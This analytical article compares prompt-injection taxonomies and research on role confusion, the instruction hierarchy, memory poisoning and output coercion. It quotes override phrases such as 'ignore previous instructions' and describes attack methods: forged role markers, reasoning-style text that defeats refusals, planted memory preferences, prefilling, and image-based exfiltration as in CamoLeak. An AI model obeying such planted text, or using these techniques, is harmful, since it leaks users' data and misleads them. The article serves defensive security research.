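Philosophers of language distinguish *using* words from *mentioning* them. A security article that prints "ignore previous instructions" mentions the phrase without instructing anyone to follow it. A user who asks for the phrase in French is also mentioning it, and the model should translate it. Riley Goodside's 2022 experiments exploited GPT-3's failure to make this distinction by placing a command in the text it was supposed to translate.

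Reynolds's "adversarial pragmatics" covers cases like these, in which safe behavior depends on whether words are in force, who issued them and what they refer to. The paper includes 18 small test items, mostly in contrasting pairs. In one pair, the first item asks for a summary of a webpage containing a command to output a colour's name, and the second gives almost the same command directly. In another, the user either asks the model to classify a quoted command or gives the command. The payloads are harmless words, so a tester can study the distinction without writing a dangerous prompt.

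Quotation marks aren't enough to decide how a model should treat quoted text. Reynolds suggests also recording who the quoted speaker is, whether the model may reproduce the words, and whether the user wants them classified, translated, summarised or carried out. Refusing to analyse a quoted command is also a mistake, because the request is legitimate. But asking for a translation of a confidential password doesn't entitle the user to see it, even though nobody is using the password as an instruction.

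An attacker can exploit this by presenting the payload as text to transform, for instance by translating it, which PIAtlas includes as a form of task embedding. The prompt then only mentions the payload instead of giving it as an instruction to follow, but the transformed text may be what the attacker wanted.

The word "previous" in the stock phrase is also ambiguous. A manufacturer's corrected leaflet may tell customers to ignore previous instructions, meaning those in an earlier leaflet. If a user uploads the leaflet for a summary, the phrase does not refer to the system prompt. One of Reynolds's items tests a similar ambiguity by giving two conflicting instructions about colours and then asking the model to follow the previous one. The reference answer was a request for clarification, but Reynolds has since reopened the item for review because that answer may be wrong.

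In a pilot with three models, Reynolds judged 36 of 54 outputs to be full successes, and the models handled both halves of a pair correctly in 12 of 24 cases. A language model that graded the same outputs agreed with Reynolds on 67% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of judgment. But it missed every output that Reynolds labeled a safety risk, even though it was given the expected behavior.

These numbers are weak evidence of how well models distinguish use from mention. There are few items, Reynolds wrote all the reference answers, and the two halves of each pair differ in the kind of response they call for as well as in whether the words are used or mentioned. The pilot is more useful as a warning that an automatic grader can agree with a human's labels on most cases but miss the rare ones that matter.

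Before choosing a category in a matrix, an analyst has to decide whether the text uses the stock phrase as an attack or only mentions it. PIAtlas assumes the analyst has already identified the text as an injection. A filter that searches for the phrase skips that decision, so it would flag a security article that quotes the phrase along with the attack.

### Three meanings of "role"

In a chat system, a role is usually the channel a message arrives through, such as system, user, assistant or tool, which the software marks with special tokens. A role can also be a persona, meaning a character or job that someone gives the model, or the position a person claims to hold, such as manager or administrator. PIAtlas puts attacks on each kind of role in a different class.

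| Meaning of "role" | What an attacker does | Class in PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation role | Imitates the format of a more trusted channel | F2 Structural Spoofing |
| Persona | Gives the model a different identity or mode | F5 Scenario Framing |
| Claimed role | Claims in prose to be someone with authority | F4 Social Engineering |

One text can combine all three techniques. If an attacker assigns a persona under a fake system label, Damianakis and Psounis record F5 for the persona and F2 for the label. They also analyse a template from AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, in which the attacker poses as the user, giving the user's name, inside a tag that presents the message as a notice to the model. The tag is F2 and the impersonation is F4. A message in the user's voice would be F4 alone if it had no label, and F2 if it had a forged user label.

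Sometimes a description of an attack doesn't reveal which role its author meant. Damianakis and Psounis tried to classify the strategies of winning teams in a 2024 competition. One strategy was to impersonate a character such as a professor. They couldn't tell from the organisers' report whether the attacker had claimed to be the professor or had told the model to be one, so they listed both possibilities. They also match "role hijacking", an entry in a 2026 scheme by Maloyan and Namiot, to claims of authority and forged role labels, although its name could also refer to personas.

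Developers routinely give their assistants names and personalities, and OpenAI's rules let users ask an assistant to play a pirate, so a persona is not an attack in itself. It becomes a role override when it displaces rules that should still apply, for example if the assistant, while playing the pirate, reveals a customer's address that it would otherwise have kept private.

Only a small difference in wording separates role override from instruction override. In PIAtlas, an attacker who declares the model's rules void has written an instruction override, while one who announces a special mode in which the rules are void has changed the situation, which is classed as F5. PIAtlas's example of a persona is a character described as having no rules. The attacker wants the same thing in each case, and the class depends on whether the text names an identity, mode or environment. That rule is easy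 to apply consistently, but it doesn't show that models respond to the two wordings differently.

InjectLab has two headings that seem to match part of this division, but the techniques OwnYourAI.com lists under them don't follow it. Role Override suggests a persona given to the model, and Identity Deception suggests a false claim about the user. Identity Swap fits Role Override well, but System Prompt Manipulation, in the same column, appears to concern the developer's instructions rather than a persona. The three techniques under Identity Deception are all leaks, so an analyst who sees a user falsely claim to be an administrator would find no technique there that fits.

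McHugh classifies personas by their effect, as a form of "privilege escalation" that gets a model to do what its training or system prompt forbids. In McHugh's example of an attack on a company's agents, a false claim of authorisation falls under a second type of privilege escalation, in which the agent misuses access it already has. Counting "role attacks" across PIAtlas, InjectLab and McHugh's model would therefore combine different things, even if each analyst followed their scheme's rules exactly.

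### Why models are open to both

Instruction override exploits the training that makes chat models useful. Developers train a model to follow instructions, but the model only weakly distinguishes the instructions it should follow from the other text it reads. An attacker can therefore redirect the model's existing tendency to obey.

Models also learn to rely on the format of a conversation. A user can't normally type the special tokens that mark roles, yet Yeung reports that many models respond to typed imitations of their own markers. One reason is that the role name inside the marker, such as "system", often has the same token number in the real marker and the imitation. Models may also respond to markers that are borrowed from other models or made up.

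Many developers divide their system prompts into sections with tags like those used in web pages, because models have seen a great deal of such text in training. This added layer of formatting is easier to forge because the tags have no reserved tokens. A tag in a stranger's document produces the same tokens as that tag in the system prompt, so an attacker who learns which tags a product uses can imitate them.

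Role override relies on a model's ability to play a character. The helpful assistant is a role that developers establish in training, and Damianakis and Psounis argue that the model's safety behavior and its choice of which instructions to follow are both tied to that role. A new persona or fictional setting replaces the situation in which the model learned to be careful. Developers could train models to reject every persona, but the models could then no longer act as tutors, game characters or practice interview partners.

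### Prompt injection as role confusion

Ye and colleagues measured what happens inside a model to try to tell whether it fails to register a conversation role or registers it but ignores the ranking of roles. The model's replies alone don't show which of these happened.

The researchers made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text, each inside a different role marker: system, user, assistant, tool or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations which marker surrounds a token. Because the passages were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations, not how users or tools typically write.

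Next they ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the average was 83%. When they marked the entire conversation as a user's message, the reasoning still scored 85%, with only 2% for the user role. The writing style produced the same internal signal as the genuine marker and outweighed a marker that contradicted it.

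The same thing happened with commands in tool results, which is closer to an ordinary indirect injection. Ye and colleagues marked users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. They call this *role confusion*, where text that sounds as if it came from a trusted role gains that role's authority.

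To test whether role confusion affects attacks, researchers added text in the style of a model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied about 60% of the time on average, compared with at most 4% for the plain requests and for standard jailbreaks. When the researchers reworded the added text in a different style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style contributed to the attack's success.

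The probe's readings also predicted which attempts would succeed. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts by how strongly the added text registered as reasoning, and success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. In a separate experiment, they made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command constant and varying the text around it, including plain statements about who was speaking. Success rose from 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text to 70% in the group where it registered most.

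The agent experiment is weaker evidence about causes, because a change in the surrounding text could affect the model in other ways. Ye and colleagues found, though, that the relationship held when they compared attempts that declared the same role. They used the probes only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the internal measurements don't cover the larger commercial models they attacked. They expect further training to teach models to recognise this attack, but think new attacks will keep appearing as long as style and markers produce the same internal signal.

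PIAtlas puts a forged passage of reasoning under Structural Spoofing and a claim in ordinary prose to be the user under Social Engineering. In these results, real markers, imitated style and plain statements about the speaker all moved the probe in the same direction. This is some evidence that models handle claims about who wrote a text in one decision, which is Damianakis and Psounis's first reason for merging classes. The evidence doesn't extend to flattery, deadlines or the rest of Social Engineering, which involve no claim about the source.

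### The instruction hierarchy

The main defence against both kinds of override is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers train the model to rank system messages above user messages, and both above tool output. Researchers have continued to develop datasets for this training, including *IH-Challenge* (2026), which is for the most advanced models.

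This defence can help only if the model can tell instructions from quotations and attribute each instruction to the right source. If role confusion is as common as the probes suggest, a model could learn the ranking perfectly and still rank an instruction wrongly because it misidentified the source.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well models follow the instruction hierarchy, using 2,323 conflicts and 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed a system instruction over a user's conflicting request 84.6% of the time, and the user's task over an instruction in a tool result 69.6% of the time. Results varied widely between models. In the tool-result tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. Companies have released newer models since then, so the averages don't describe the best ones now available.

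The results also depended on the injected instruction's purpose. In the tool-result tests, the models resisted about 80% of attempts to make them disclose information, but only half of attempts to change the language, wording or layout of the reply. A company that tests only for data theft could therefore overestimate how well its assistant resists other kinds of instructions in documents.

When McCauley and colleagues added clauses to a system rule, telling the model to resist attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% on the same set of direct requests.

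In their benchmark, McCauley and colleagues wrote the instructions in tool results in four ways: as a plain addition, with formatting that imitates a boundary, with an acknowledgement of the surrounding content, and with a further request to pause the original task. How much stronger warnings in the system prompt helped depended on the model and the version. This supports recording format imitation separately from a plain command, since a defence may not work equally well against both. None of the four versions uses a persona, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the same holds for role override.

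Laddha and colleagues found that the system role can be a weak safeguard. When an instruction placed first, in the system message, conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines most of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, followed the system message in 63% and 76% of conflicts. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed an instruction less often in the system message than in a labeled user message with the same wording, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 26 configurations.

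That last drop may have come from the instruction's position relative to the tool descriptions. The software places those descriptions alongside the system message, so moving the instruction also changed its position relative to them, and the drop didn't appear in tasks without tools. The tests also used mostly artificial, one-line instructions and only open-weight models. Even so, a developer can't assume that putting a rule in the system prompt protects it.

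Laddha and colleagues searched models' replies to two competing instructions for phrases that would flag or hedge the conflict, and found them in at most 2.92% of replies. An analyst who has only the reply will therefore seldom learn that the model dropped an instruction, and needs the full context to find out which one.

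## Contextual poisoning

In contextual poisoning, an attacker plants text where it will influence a model later. The planting and the harm can happen in different conversations, so even a complete log of the conversation where the harm occurred may not show who wrote the text. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents with memories, an agent reads an imported note with an instruction to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and saves this as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary that should name Northstar Travel as the recipient. The agent names Harbor Clearing instead, and the task looks finished to the user.

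### Four meanings of poisoning

Security writers use "poisoning" for attacks on four different things. The closest entries in ATLAS are as follows.

| What the attacker poisons | How it affects the model later | ATLAS entry | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's memory | The application adds saved notes to later conversations | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | Persistence |
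| An ongoing conversation | Earlier messages stay in the context | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Thread (AML.T0080.001) | Persistence |
| A document store | The application retrieves a planted passage | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Persistence |
| A document store | The model mistakes part of a passage for a separate document | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | Defense Evasion |
| Training data | Training changes the model itself | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Persistence |

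MITRE added AI Agent Context Poisoning on 30 September 2025. It defines the technique as manipulating the context of an agent's model to influence what the agent writes or does, which lets an attacker "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". The Memory form lasts across future chats. Users control a chatbot's memory through ordinary conversation, so an attacker can write to it by direct or indirect injection. The Thread form lasts for the rest of one conversation, which may be long and include several people. If an agent works in a shared Slack channel, one person's message can change how it answers everyone else.

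False RAG Entry Injection, which dates from 12 March 2025, is narrower than its name suggests. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the context. The attacker hides a passage inside an ordinary document and formats it to look like a separate search result, perhaps with an invented title, author and date. When the application retrieves that document, the model treats the hidden passage as another source. MITRE files the technique under Defense Evasion because it gets past tools that monitor the data and because nobody can delete the false document directly. Its distinctive feature is the forged format, which resembles Structural Spoofing in PIAtlas.

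RAG Poisoning, added on the same day, is the general entry for malicious content in a document store. It overlaps with AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which MITRE added in November 2025 for data that an agent reaches through a tool. Since that entry also lists knowledge bases and search indexes, an analyst could file a doctored page on a company wiki under either.

Poisoned training data doesn't belong under contextual poisoning, because the model can misbehave even when its context is clean. The remedy also differs, since a company can delete a false memory but has to retrain or replace a poisoned model. Some schemes still group them together. For example, Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's guide to threats and incidents, includes Poison Training Data in its scenario for poisoned knowledge bases.

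OWASP classifies contextual poisoning differently in two of its lists. Its list for AI agents has a single category, Memory and Context Poisoning, which covers document stores, memories and context windows, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has no such category, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings used for document search.

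### A technique, a channel or a separate field

Designers of these schemes also disagree about whether contextual poisoning is a kind of attack. MITRE lists it as a technique, while Damianakis and Psounis place it under Delivery. McHugh records persistence in a separate field, with values such as *none*, *memory*, *config* (a settings file), *corpus* (a document collection) and *fine_tune* (further training). In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the problem stored prompt injection and trace it from the original text to its activation in a later session.

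*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory poisoning is "fundamentally different from prompt injection" because an injection's text has to be in the context every time it works, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. This slightly overstates the difference, since a saved note also has to return to the context before it can affect anything. But the application puts it there, so the attacker doesn't have to come back.

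Two cases show what each arrangement can and can't record.

### A false fact with no instruction

In an example from Dash and colleagues, a document about a company's network describes re-entering one's password at a web address as standard procedure for staying on the wifi. The address belongs to the attacker. An agent reads the document while doing another task and saves the claim as company policy. The document contains no instructions for the agent.

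ATLAS can cover this, but some of its techniques fit better than others. RAG Poisoning and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning explicitly include false or misleading information. AI Agent Context Poisoning is defined broadly enough to include it, but MITRE's explanation describes an attacker who prompts a model to add "instructions or preferences" to its memory. In the wifi example, though, the agent saves the claim because its developer told it to keep useful information.

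Contextual poisoning is harder to classify in PIAtlas, because Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as text constructed so that the model treats it as a high-authority instruction. A false fact isn't an instruction, so it arguably falls outside the taxonomy, and even the label "plain command" doesn't fit. An analyst could reply that describing a standard procedure amounts to telling people to follow it, but that argument is weaker for a bare statement, such as a supplier's new bank details, which could do just as much damage.

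In McHugh's model, the analyst can enter *memory* in the persistence field and mark the delivery as indirect. But McHugh expects every class of attack to have a payload, the instruction that executes, and there is none here. Under McHugh's labelling rules, the whole text would probably count as the carrier, the part that passes for ordinary work.

### A preference that takes effect weeks later

Microsoft (2026) describes a finance director who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The button opens an AI assistant with a pre-filled message containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember a certain supplier as the best. Weeks later, the director asks for a comparison of suppliers, the assistant strongly recommends that supplier, and the director signs a large contract.

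The director is a hypothetical example, but companies do use these buttons. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many assistants saved the preference. It notes that the effect varied between products and over time.

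All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, and Microsoft distinguishes them from hackers and scammers. That distinction may affect the evidence label in ATLAS, where the Memory entry is still marked Demonstrated. If a company that plants advertising in a stranger's assistant counts as an attacker, the entry should be marked Realized.

Microsoft labelled the campaign with three entries: Malicious Link from ATT&CK for the click, LLM Prompt Injection from ATLAS for the model acting on the text, and AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory, also from ATLAS, for the saved preference. None covers the biased recommendation, which is where the harm occurs, so an analyst would have to add an entry under Impact. The ATLAS technique Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) does not fit because it is for text that tells a model to wait for a keyword or a later message, and the supplier preference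 applies whenever the subject comes up.

PIAtlas classifies the request to remember a supplier as a plain command, the same label it gives a request with only an immediate effect. The label also doesn't record a change in the text's apparent authority. Damianakis and Psounis place a user's own settings on the same tier as the user's messages, but they place memories that an application extracts automatically on the lowest tier, which has no authority. If both are stored in one list of saved preferences, the model cannot reliably identify an entry's tier.

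McHugh's persistence field fits this case best. It can apply to any wording and any route, and McHugh separates the time when the text is written from the later time when the model reads it. The delivery field is harder to fill in because the attacker's text is in the user's message, yet the user is the victim. Pasted text causes the same problem. Intrinsec classifies the campaign as indirect injection.

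Intrinsec counts two research cases and no real incidents of knowledge-base poisoning. If it had grouped memories with document stores, as OWASP does in its list for agents, it would have counted one real incident.

A matrix can combine these approaches by listing the planting of false content as a technique and recording in a separate field how long any planted text remains. MITRE's factors for a new entry, which include what a technique requires and how defenders detect and mitigate it, support listing contextual poisoning as a technique. It requires somewhere for text to remain, and defenders can detect it by watching what enters that place and mitigate it there even if they missed the original message. PIAtlas can still exclude it without inconsistency, since it covers only how attacks are constructed.

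### Measuring the write and the later action

Most tests of prompt injection cover one session, so they can't measure effects that appear in the next. To measure these effects, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attacks. After an agent finishes a task involving the attacker's text, a language model checks whether the agent's memory now contains the attacker's message. The researchers then ask a related question in a new session and check whether the answer reflects that message.

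The tests covered two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On average, the attacker's message entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and HERMES's in 67%. When the message entered memory, it affected the later session 17% of the time for OpenClaw and 65% for HERMES.

The gap was wider for false facts that contained no instruction. OpenClaw saved 8% of them and HERMES saved 65%. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

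Putting memories in the system prompt gives any text a stranger has planted in them the same standing as the developer's instructions. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a weakness of this kind that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a software project and approved the agent's suggestion to install its packages. Malicious content then reached the agent's memory, settings and system prompt, and could affect other projects even after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing users' memories from the system prompt. An analyst using McHugh's model would need two persistence values for this case, *memory* and *config*. The attack also relied on an installed package, not on language alone.

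*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems while keeping the agent's model fixed. The researchers built 155 sequences of tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and added the attacker's text to one tool result in each. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks. These are the results for sequences within one kind of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and text that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system.

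| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the text | Later tasks for which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

"Saved" includes rewritten versions and fragments, so the saving and retrieval figures depend partly on the grading model's judgment. Even so, saving the text clearly predicted poorly what happened next. Graphiti saved it almost every time but often left it out when retrieving facts for a new task. A company that counts every poisoned memory as a successful attack would get a much higher total than one that counts only later actions.

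The reverse also happened when Yang and colleagues tuned the text to each system. Agents using Mem0 obeyed it immediately in only 10% of runs but acted on it later in 40%. A tester who stopped after the first session would have missed most of those cases.

In longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the effect usually faded. Letta was an exception, and its agents still acted on the text in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. But when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero, while the other four systems still showed some effect, in at most 5% of later tasks. A planted preference can therefore last, but whether it does depends heavily on what else the agent has saved, and tests that start with an empty memory probably overstate the risk.

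*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about an earlier attack. Its inventors reported getting text into memory more than 95% of the time, but they tested it largely in idealised or controlled settings.

A scheme that labels one text at a time can miss an attack spread across several records. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents in *MemPoison* and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Some of these attacks used several records that each looked plausible and often had to be retrieved together to work, so an analyst who examined them individually could reasonably label none of them an attack. They also found that text from tools or other agents corrupted responses more often than text from users, which is a reason to record the source of every memory write.

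### Records and reviews for stored text

Filters on incoming messages are a weaker defence against contextual poisoning than against ordinary injection. Dash and colleagues ran four published injection detectors on their attacks. The best one caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. After retraining on memory attacks, one of the other detectors caught the two kinds at nearly the same rate, but still caught fewer than half of each.

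Dash and colleagues instead recommend defences that apply when an agent saves information. Developers can specify what an agent may store, rather than vaguely telling it to keep anything important. They can also keep a provenance record, which shows where each memory came from, so that the application can give less weight to an entry from a web page than to one from the user. Without this record, both entries have the same authority once they are in the same list.

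The record of a text's provenance has to follow the text through later changes. Yang and colleagues traced each poisoned memory that their agents retrieved, and found that the text could survive in the original entry or in new entries that the agent wrote while doing later tasks. Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text included at least one of these later entries. Deleting the original would not have removed them. If an agent saves a summary of a stranger's email, the summary should carry the email's provenance, or it will look like the agent's own work.

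Reviewing stored memories can catch what a filter missed. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words like "remember" or "trusted source". That search can find the promotional buttons, which all used such wording, but it would miss the false wifi policy. A reviewer couldn't tell from the wording of that entry that it was false either, and would need the provenance record to find and check the source.

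These recommendations are reasonable but largely untested. Dash and colleagues didn't measure how much provenance records or reviews reduce successful attacks, and Yang and colleagues leave defences to future work. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has a page for this technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, but the page repeats the ATLAS definition and doesn't yet list any of the artifacts, such as files or records, that D3FEND uses to link attacks to defences.

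## Manipulation of the model's output

Classification schemes for language attacks use "output manipulation" in two senses. It can mean a method, in which the attacker dictates the form of a reply so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise have refused. It can also mean the attacker's goal, such as a reply that is false, reveals a secret or contains forbidden material. The assistant that recommended a planted supplier gave a manipulated reply in the second sense, although nobody had dictated its form.

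### Constraining the reply

PIAtlas covers manipulation of the model's output in its Output Coercion class, which has three techniques. *Response priming* dictates how the reply, or the reasoning before it, must begin. *Refusal suppression* bans the ways a model declines, adds warnings or asks for confirmation. *Forced format* prescribes a format, such as a table with fixed fields, that leaves no room for a refusal or for the user's own task.

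Damianakis and Psounis trace the weakness partly to how models generate text. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that starts as if complying tends to continue that way. Developers also train models to follow requests about format, because other programs often have to parse the replies.

The class requires a hard constraint, so a request for a careful or detailed answer doesn't count. Membership depends on what the attacker's text says, not on its effect. A meaningless string that makes a model begin its reply by agreeing belongs under Obfuscation, because it contains no readable constraint.

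### What the attacker gets

APE lists the results of an attack as objectives, separately from techniques. It classes false, slanted or forbidden replies under integrity, and leaked secrets under confidentiality. When "output manipulation" refers to a result, it therefore covers two of APE's three impacts.

Asking a model to alter its answer can be either a means or the goal of an attack. An attacker may ask for a secret in encoded form so that a filter on the reply doesn't recognise it. BIPIA, a set of test attacks on AI applications, includes injections that also ask for an encoded or misspelled answer, but their only aim is to spoil the answer. Damianakis and Psounis label both requests "altered answer", and mark BIPIA's as partly a goal and so partly outside their taxonomy.

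InjectLab doesn't make clear which meaning of Output Manipulation applies. Howard calls all six tactics objectives, which suggests that Output Manipulation is an end, but never defines the term. Each of the three techniques that *Enterprise AI Analysis of InjectLab* lists in the column can be read either way.

| Technique | Read as a means | Read as an end |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion Steering | Appealing to emotion to get the model to comply | Making the reply alarming or flattering |
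| Censorship Bypass | Getting past a safeguard | Obtaining the forbidden content |
| Bias Injection | Adding slanted material to the context | Obtaining a slanted reply |

Emotion Steering would count as Social Engineering in PIAtlas under the first reading and as a goal under the second. None of the three clearly fits an attack that forces a fixed format or one that puts a wrong price in a report.

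### Two boundary rules

Two rules separate Output Coercion from the classes closest to it. Under the first, text that dictates the assistant's next reply is Output Coercion, while text that fakes an earlier reply is Structural Spoofing because it misrepresents who wrote something. An injection that claims the assistant has already finished its task therefore belongs to a different class from one that orders the assistant to begin its reply by saying it has finished, even when the two use nearly the same words.

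Prefilling makes this rule harder to apply. Some services let the caller write the first words of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. Those words are in the assistant's turn, although the model didn't write them, and they also determine what comes next. Damianakis and Psounis name both classes as the closest matches for AdaPPA, a published prefilling attack. They list restrictions on prefilling among the defences against Output Coercion.

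Under the second rule, text that forbids the model to refuse is Output Coercion, while text that argues against refusing, for instance by claiming that refusing would betray the model's purpose, is Social Engineering.

Damianakis and Psounis tested this second rule on 300 texts, comparing labels from a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with those of the paper's first author. The labels swapped the two classes for only one text, which the author labeled a ban and the model labeled an argument. This shows that a model can apply the written rule much as one of its inventors does, but not that independent analysts would agree. The test covered four boundaries, but not the one between a faked earlier reply and a dictated next one.

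Refusal Hijacking, one of the techniques that HiddenLayer added to APE in 2026, fits neither side of the second rule. The attacker prescribes a refusal that contains the restricted content, rather than forbidding a refusal or arguing against one. HiddenLayer puts the technique under Context Manipulation, even though the attacker shapes the reply. Damianakis and Psounis classify it either under Instruction Manipulation, as a conditional instruction, or under Output Coercion, as a "staged denial", in which the reply opens with a refusal and then complies. A monitor that counts refusals by their opening words would record such an attack as a failure.

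### When text becomes action

A model connected to tools produces only text. To send an email, it writes the email tool's name, an address and a message in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software then sends the email. If an attacker manipulates this output, the manipulated text is a command that the user may never see.

Displaying a reply can also cause an action. Many chat applications fetch images from web addresses in the reply, and those requests can carry information to whoever controls the address. In October 2025 the company Legit Security disclosed CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat. A hidden comment in a proposed code change instructed the assistant to answer with a series of images, one for each letter, so that the application leaked private data one character at a time as it loaded the images. Damianakis and Psounis label the required output format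 Output Coercion and leave the theft outside the taxonomy, but in this case the format was also how the data escaped.

Attackers can also dictate a reply to influence the user. In RoguePilot, which Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, instructions hidden in a GitHub issue scripted what Copilot told the user before each step of an attack that leaked an access token. Damianakis and Psounis label this response priming because the script constrained the model. The script was presumably meant to make the steps look normal to the user.

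InjectLab has a separate column, Execution Hijack, for attacks that make a system act. All three of its techniques have close counterparts among APE's objectives:

- *Plugin Abuse* resembles unauthorised tool use.
- *Redirected Intent* resembles a redirected task.
- *Task Loop Injection* resembles the exhaustion of agent loops, which APE puts under availability.

This suggests that Execution Hijack is a consequence of an attack rather than another way of writing one. Suppose a malicious email asks an assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. An assistant without tools might draft a message for the user to check, while one with permission to send email might leak the notes. The attacker's words are the same in both cases, but a user of InjectLab would probably file the first under Output Manipulation and the second under Execution Hijack.

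The action is still worth recording separately because it differs in requirements, detection and mitigations, three of MITRE's six factors. It requires a tool or a display that acts on text, it leaves a record in the software's logs, and a developer can limit it by restricting permissions or asking the user to confirm. Execution Hijack therefore works as an objective or a stage in an attack, but not well as an alternative to Role Override, because an attacker can use a persona to get a model to misuse a tool.

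### False entries in generated documents

An output can do harm without triggering any tool if people or other programs rely on it. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested this on industrial documents that companies use to show compliance or make decisions. They gave five models six tasks: producing product records, hazard summaries, maintenance orders, compliance data extracted from suppliers' quotes, inspection reports and customs classifications. Each task had five invented source documents. They put the attacker's text either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt, then searched the model's output for known signs that the attack had succeeded.

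Attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. The table gives the range of success rates across the six tasks for each kind of attack, averaged over all five models, and the rate for the most resistant model, a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic.

| Attack | Effect the attacker wanted | Success across the six tasks | Success against Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The model carries out a different instruction | 36–58% | 0% |
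| Suppression | The document omits required information | 27–78% | 5% |
| Falsification | The document contains false information | 74–97% | 45% |
| Schema break | The document departs from the required format | 61–71% | 1% |
| Exfiltration | The document reveals information it should leave out | 61–71% | 2% |

The last four rows describe goals, but "override" is a method that an attacker could use to falsify a price, for example, so the categories overlap. It's also impossible to tell from the figures whether falsification succeeded more often because of its goal or its wording. Watson and colleagues suggest the wording mattered. In a falsifying injection, the attacker tells the model that some information is wrong and needs changing, which resembles an ordinary correction and doesn't openly ask the model to break its instructions.

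One of the defences PIAtlas pairs with Output Coercion is checking a document against a schema, a list of the fields it may contain. Watson and colleagues used schemas that prohibited extra fields and think this limited the schema breaks, though they didn't run the same attacks without the restriction. A false price would still pass such a check because it is in the right field and has the right format. The researchers recommend comparing important values with a second source.

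A model can recognise an attack and still give the attacker what they wanted. In one trial, Claude Sonnet noticed a suspicious confidential section in a supplier's document and added a warning to its report, but the warning repeated the confidential reference number. In another, it reported an attempt to change a quoted price to one cent and used the real price of $11,040. A search for the false price could count that warning as a successful attack if it covered the whole document rather than only the price field.

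There are other reasons to treat the exact rates with some caution. Watson and colleagues didn't check whether the models' ordinary documents were correct, so some apparent suppressions may be omissions that would have happened without the attack. Their design, with three versions of each attack, implies 4,500 trials, but the number they report would fit two versions. They also call the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. The other four models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of them are small open-weight models with success rates above 80%, which raise the overall success rate considerably.

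### One model's output is another's context

A generated document often goes straight into another program, which may contain its own model. If it does, the first model's response R₁ becomes part of the second model's data d₂. An analyst would call a false price in the document manipulated output when investigating the first model and poisoned context when investigating the second. In the second case, the analyst would probably find no attacker's instruction, only a figure in a document that the company's own software had produced.

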